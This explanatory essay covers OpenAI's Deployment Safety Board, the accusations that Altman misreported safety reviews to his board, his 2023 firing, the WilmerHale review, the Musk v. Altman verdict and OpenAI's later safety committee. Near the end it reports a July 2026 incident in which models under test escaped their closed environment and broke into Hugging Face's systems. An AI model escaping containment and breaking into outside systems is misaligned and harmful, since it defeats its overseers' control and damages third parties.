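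There is a reasonable case that GPT-4 Turbo did not need a new review, because the DSB had already examined GPT-4 and the companies had not defined "deployment". If the new version added no dangerous capabilities, a second review might have taken time and only repeated the first. Murati said she sent the model through to be safe, which suggests that she was not certain the rules required it.

The companies' published wording suggests that GPT-4 Turbo did need a review. GPT-4 was above the capability threshold for review, so an update that was about as capable would be too, whatever it cost to run. A lower price doesn't make a model safer, since it lets more people use the model more often. An update can also change how a model behaves, so test results for the old version may not hold for the new one.

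Even if Altman read the rule correctly, what he told Murati could still have been false. By her account, he said the lawyers had told him no review was needed, and that is false if they hadn't, even if they would have agreed with him. If he had instead given his own reasons for seeing no need for a review, she could have argued with him, because she was better placed than he was to judge whether a new model was different enough to need testing. She had much less standing to argue with the legal department about what an agreement with Microsoft required.

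Altman's public answers have not gone into this level of detail. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers brought up the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner when they cross-examined him. When The Verge once asked why he thought the directors had lost trust in him, he said that it would be "a better question for them", as Peters recalls. The directors cannot say which lawyer Altman had in mind, if there was one, but Altman can, and Kwon can in part.

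## How much did these cases count in Altman's firing, and what came of them?

In its 17 November statement, OpenAI (2023) gave only one reason for dismissing Altman, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the directors in doing their job, and it gave no examples. McCauley later confirmed under oath that the DSB cases were among the things the directors had in mind, but these cases were part of a long list of complaints and probably would not have led the board to fire Altman on their own.

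### Why the directors gave no examples

Hagey's explanation is that the directors were protecting Murati. The blogger Reece (2025) quotes her book, in which the directors felt unable to reveal that Murati had given them some of their most detailed evidence against Altman. They were also counting on her to calm the staff while they looked for a permanent chief executive. In their statement, they had just named her interim chief executive and praised her as the leader of the company's research, product and safety work. Naming her as a source might have made it look as if she had informed on her boss to get the job.

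This explains their silence about GPT-4 Turbo, because that story came from Murati, but not their silence about the GPT-4 features. Toner had found the missing approvals herself, and the directors could have cited the paperwork without mentioning anyone else. They could perhaps also have mentioned the India test without naming the employee who told McCauley, though that would have meant publicly accusing OpenAI's main partner of breaking the DSB's rules. Mowshowitz points out that the explanation has another gap, because the directors did not tell Murati herself why they had fired Altman, even as they asked her to replace him.

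Toner gave her fullest account of the firing in May 2024, in The TED AI Show episode *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*. The host said she had been advised to keep quiet during an internal investigation, and had done so. That investigation began three weeks after the firing, so it can't explain the silence in November.

According to Toner, staff heard that either Altman would return at once with new directors of his choosing or the company would be destroyed. Some employees were about to make a lot of money from a share sale, and others feared that Altman would retaliate if they opposed him. Murati, who was supposed to prevent a revolt, ended up leading it, and on 21 November the directors agreed to take Altman back. A concrete example would have given staff something to check, but it probably would not have changed the outcome, since two missing approvals look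 minor next to the possible collapse of one's employer.

### The DSB cases among the other complaints

The other complaints were at least as serious. Altman released ChatGPT without telling the directors. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that he also personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund while claiming, as Toner put it, to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company. He said his ownership was temporary and for tax reasons. In October 2023 he allegedly told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should step down over a paper Toner had co-written. McCauley had not said this. Mowshowitz thinks this lie, if it happened, was enough by itself to require Altman's dismissal.

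In her podcast interview, Toner gave the clearest statement by a director that safety reviews were among the reasons for the firing. She said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information "on multiple occasions" about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not know how well those processes were working or what needed to change. She did not name the DSB, but she most likely had it in mind.

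But only the case of the GPT-4 features clearly matches Toner's description. The complaint about India is that Altman said nothing, and he made the remark about GPT-4 Turbo to Murati. Toner may have been speaking loosely and counting all three. Or there may have been other occasions that nobody has made public, since she also said she couldn't share all her examples.

Toner said that no single incident had caused the firing, and that "after years of this kind of thing" the four directors who fired Altman could no longer believe what he told them. The timing supports her account, since the two cases from 2022 were already about a year old when the directors acted. In the meantime, she said, they had responded by working on better structures and processes for overseeing the company.

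The situation changed in October 2023, when two executives began to describe their own experiences with Altman. Toner said they spoke of "psychological abuse", did not believe he would change, and sent screenshots as evidence. She added that they had since tried to play this down. She did not name them, but Murati was almost certainly one. The directors received the story about GPT-4 Turbo in the same period, as one of dozens of examples Sutskever had collected.

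The directors would probably have fired Altman even if the DSB had never existed, but the 2022 cases made the executives easier to believe. Toner had already caught Altman in one incorrect statement about the DSB's approvals, so an account of him misreporting the lawyers' view of the DSB would have sounded familiar.

### The WilmerHale review

After Altman's return, a special committee of OpenAI's directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the firing. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI announced the outcome and said the directors had "full confidence" in Altman, who rejoined the board.

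According to the committee's summary, WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the previous directors had led to the firing. The directors' decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

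WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. This casts doubt on the November statement's claim that the decision followed a "deliberative review process", although Toner said that the directors had discussed it intensively for several weeks.

WilmerHale concluded that the November statement "accurately recounted" the directors' decision and their reasons for it, meaning that they did fire Altman because they thought he had not been candid. The summary does not establish whether they were right about him. It also doesn't mention the DSB or any of the three cases, although lawyers who examined the complaints brought to the previous directors would presumably have read Sutskever's memo.

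According to Tech Brew's summary, The New Yorker reported that WilmerHale's inquiry produced no written report. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) had earlier stated that the lawyers submitted a report, which OpenAI chose not to publish. The New Yorker is more likely to be right, because OpenAI's announcement mentions several briefings by WilmerHale but no written report. If there was no report, outsiders cannot find out whether the firm looked into the DSB's approvals, and even directors who joined later may have had to rely on what their colleagues remembered.

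### A safety procedure and a question of candour

Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, told reporters that the firing was "simply a breakdown in trust", OODA Loop reported. The DSB cases could still have counted, because directors can lose trust in someone who misstates what a safety review approved, even if they think the products are safe. Toner did not need to believe that the GPT-4 features were dangerous to object to what Altman had said about them.

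Mowshowitz, one of Altman's harsher critics, agrees with WilmerHale on this point. He argues that ordinary misconduct by a chief executive led to the firing, and that Altman's allies spread the story of a plot by people worried about AI safety.

Still, candour mattered so much to these directors partly because of safety. They could not put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit without knowing what the company's safety reviews had decided. Toner and McCauley later wrote in the Economist that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). This wider conclusion about how AI companies are run would apply even to a company with an honest chief executive.

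WilmerHale's finding is therefore probably right about why the directors acted. But it does not show that OpenAI and Microsoft had followed their safety procedures, and Microsoft admitted a few months later that it had not followed them in India.

### Altman's defence and the verdict

Altman gave his general answer to the jury in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026, describing himself as an "honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). He said of the firing that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also criticised how the directors had handled his removal and said he wasn't aware of some of the specific accusations, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

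Altman could plausibly have been unaware of the accusations in November 2023, since the directors had not raised their complaints with him. It is harder to believe that he was still unaware of those about the DSB cases by May 2026. The Wall Street Journal and the New Yorker had both described the cases by then, and Murati's deposition had been played to the same jury six days earlier. But the news reports don't make clear which accusations he meant.

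Altman's denial is about his intentions, not whether his statements were correct. The word "misunderstandings" fits what may have happened with GPT-4 Turbo, but it fits his silence about the India test less well.

A kinder explanation than deceit is that Altman avoids conflict and says whatever will get him through an awkward conversation. Citing the legal department would have spared him an argument with Murati, and the explanation also fits her complaint that he told different people opposite things. Bad news about Microsoft would have made a directors' meeting unpleasant. This is only a partial defence, because false reassurance would leave directors misinformed whatever his motive.

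On 18 May 2026 the jury found for Altman and OpenAI because Musk had sued after the deadline set by the statute of limitations. Newsday reported that Musk had wanted Altman removed from the company's leadership, but the verdict left Altman in charge.

The jury did not have to decide whether Altman had misled the directors about the DSB. Even a verdict on the merits might not have settled that, since the suit, as Axios summarised it, accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission. The testimony about safety reviews was mainly relevant to Altman's credibility, so OpenAI can't fairly cite the verdict as clearing him of these allegations.

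### How safety decisions reach the directors now

In December 2023, a month after the firing, OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for measuring a model's most serious risks and deciding whether to release it. An internal advisory group would send its recommendations to the company's leadership and directors at the same time, according to Sumability's *OpenAI Forms Safety Board to Assess AI Risks, Can Veto Risky Systems*, a short digest of press coverage. The directors could overrule the leadership.

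With simultaneous reports, the directors would have received the DSB's decisions when Altman did and known at once that it had approved only one of the three GPT-4 features. The reports would have helped much less with the India test, because Microsoft ran it without seeking the DSB's approval and there was no decision to report. If Murati had believed Altman about GPT-4 Turbo and the model had skipped its review, the reports would not have helped, because there would again have been no decision to report. Directors who want to catch skipped reviews also need a list of everything the company is about to release.

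In 2024 the directors set up a Safety and Security Committee, which at first could only make recommendations to the other directors. OpenAI (2024) named Altman as one of its first four members, an odd choice given that the previous directors had complained that he gave them inaccurate information about safety. The Decoder reported that later that year OpenAI made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, and gave it the power to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* promised the committee regular reports on current and future models, including the results of monitoring after release.

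OpenAI's leaders still make the first decision. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group recommends safeguards, the leaders accept or reject them, and the committee oversees the result. The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on conditions, including that the committee stay with the nonprofit and be able to halt releases.

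The committee has used its power. Kolter testified at the trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee's requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), a review by critics of the restructuring, reports the testimony and notes that OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the delays happened, or published the contract that sets out the committee's rights. Even so, outsiders know more about this committee's record than about the DSB's.

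Critics mainly worry that the committee depends on the company for information, much as Toner and McCauley did, because its members are part-time directors and it has no known staff of its own. An incident in July 2026 gave them grounds for this worry. OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee before the break-in.

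OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, OpenAI added Paul Christiano to the committee. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which had tested early versions of GPT-4, so he could question technical reports himself. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". So far, the DSB's decisions and most of the committee's would not meet that standard.

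### Does the DSB still exist?

Neither company appears to have announced the end of the DSB, but neither seems to have described it as active since October 2023, when Microsoft explained its procedure to the British government. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, updated in February 2026, does not mention the DSB. Under that framework, Microsoft's own executives or their delegates make the final decision on deploying a model.

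The DSB's absence from the framework is weaker evidence than it seems, because the framework mostly covers models that Microsoft develops itself or retrains heavily. An OpenAI model that Microsoft sells mostly unchanged could still go through a joint review under a separate agreement. But the DSB has more likely lapsed or become a formality, because it would be strange for every recent public account to omit a working panel with power over both companies' releases.

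Microsoft has at least clarified one question that the companies left open in 2022. Its framework gives "the ability to fine-tune the model" as an example of a change that calls for a new assessment of a model already in use. Fine-tuning was one of the GPT-4 features at issue when Toner looked for the DSB's approvals.

A test like the one in India would be harder to prevent under the newer arrangements. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, says the Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices "across all of OpenAI". That does not include Microsoft. Unless the DSB survives or a private contract does the same job, no joint body could forbid Microsoft from testing an OpenAI model on the public before OpenAI had cleared it.
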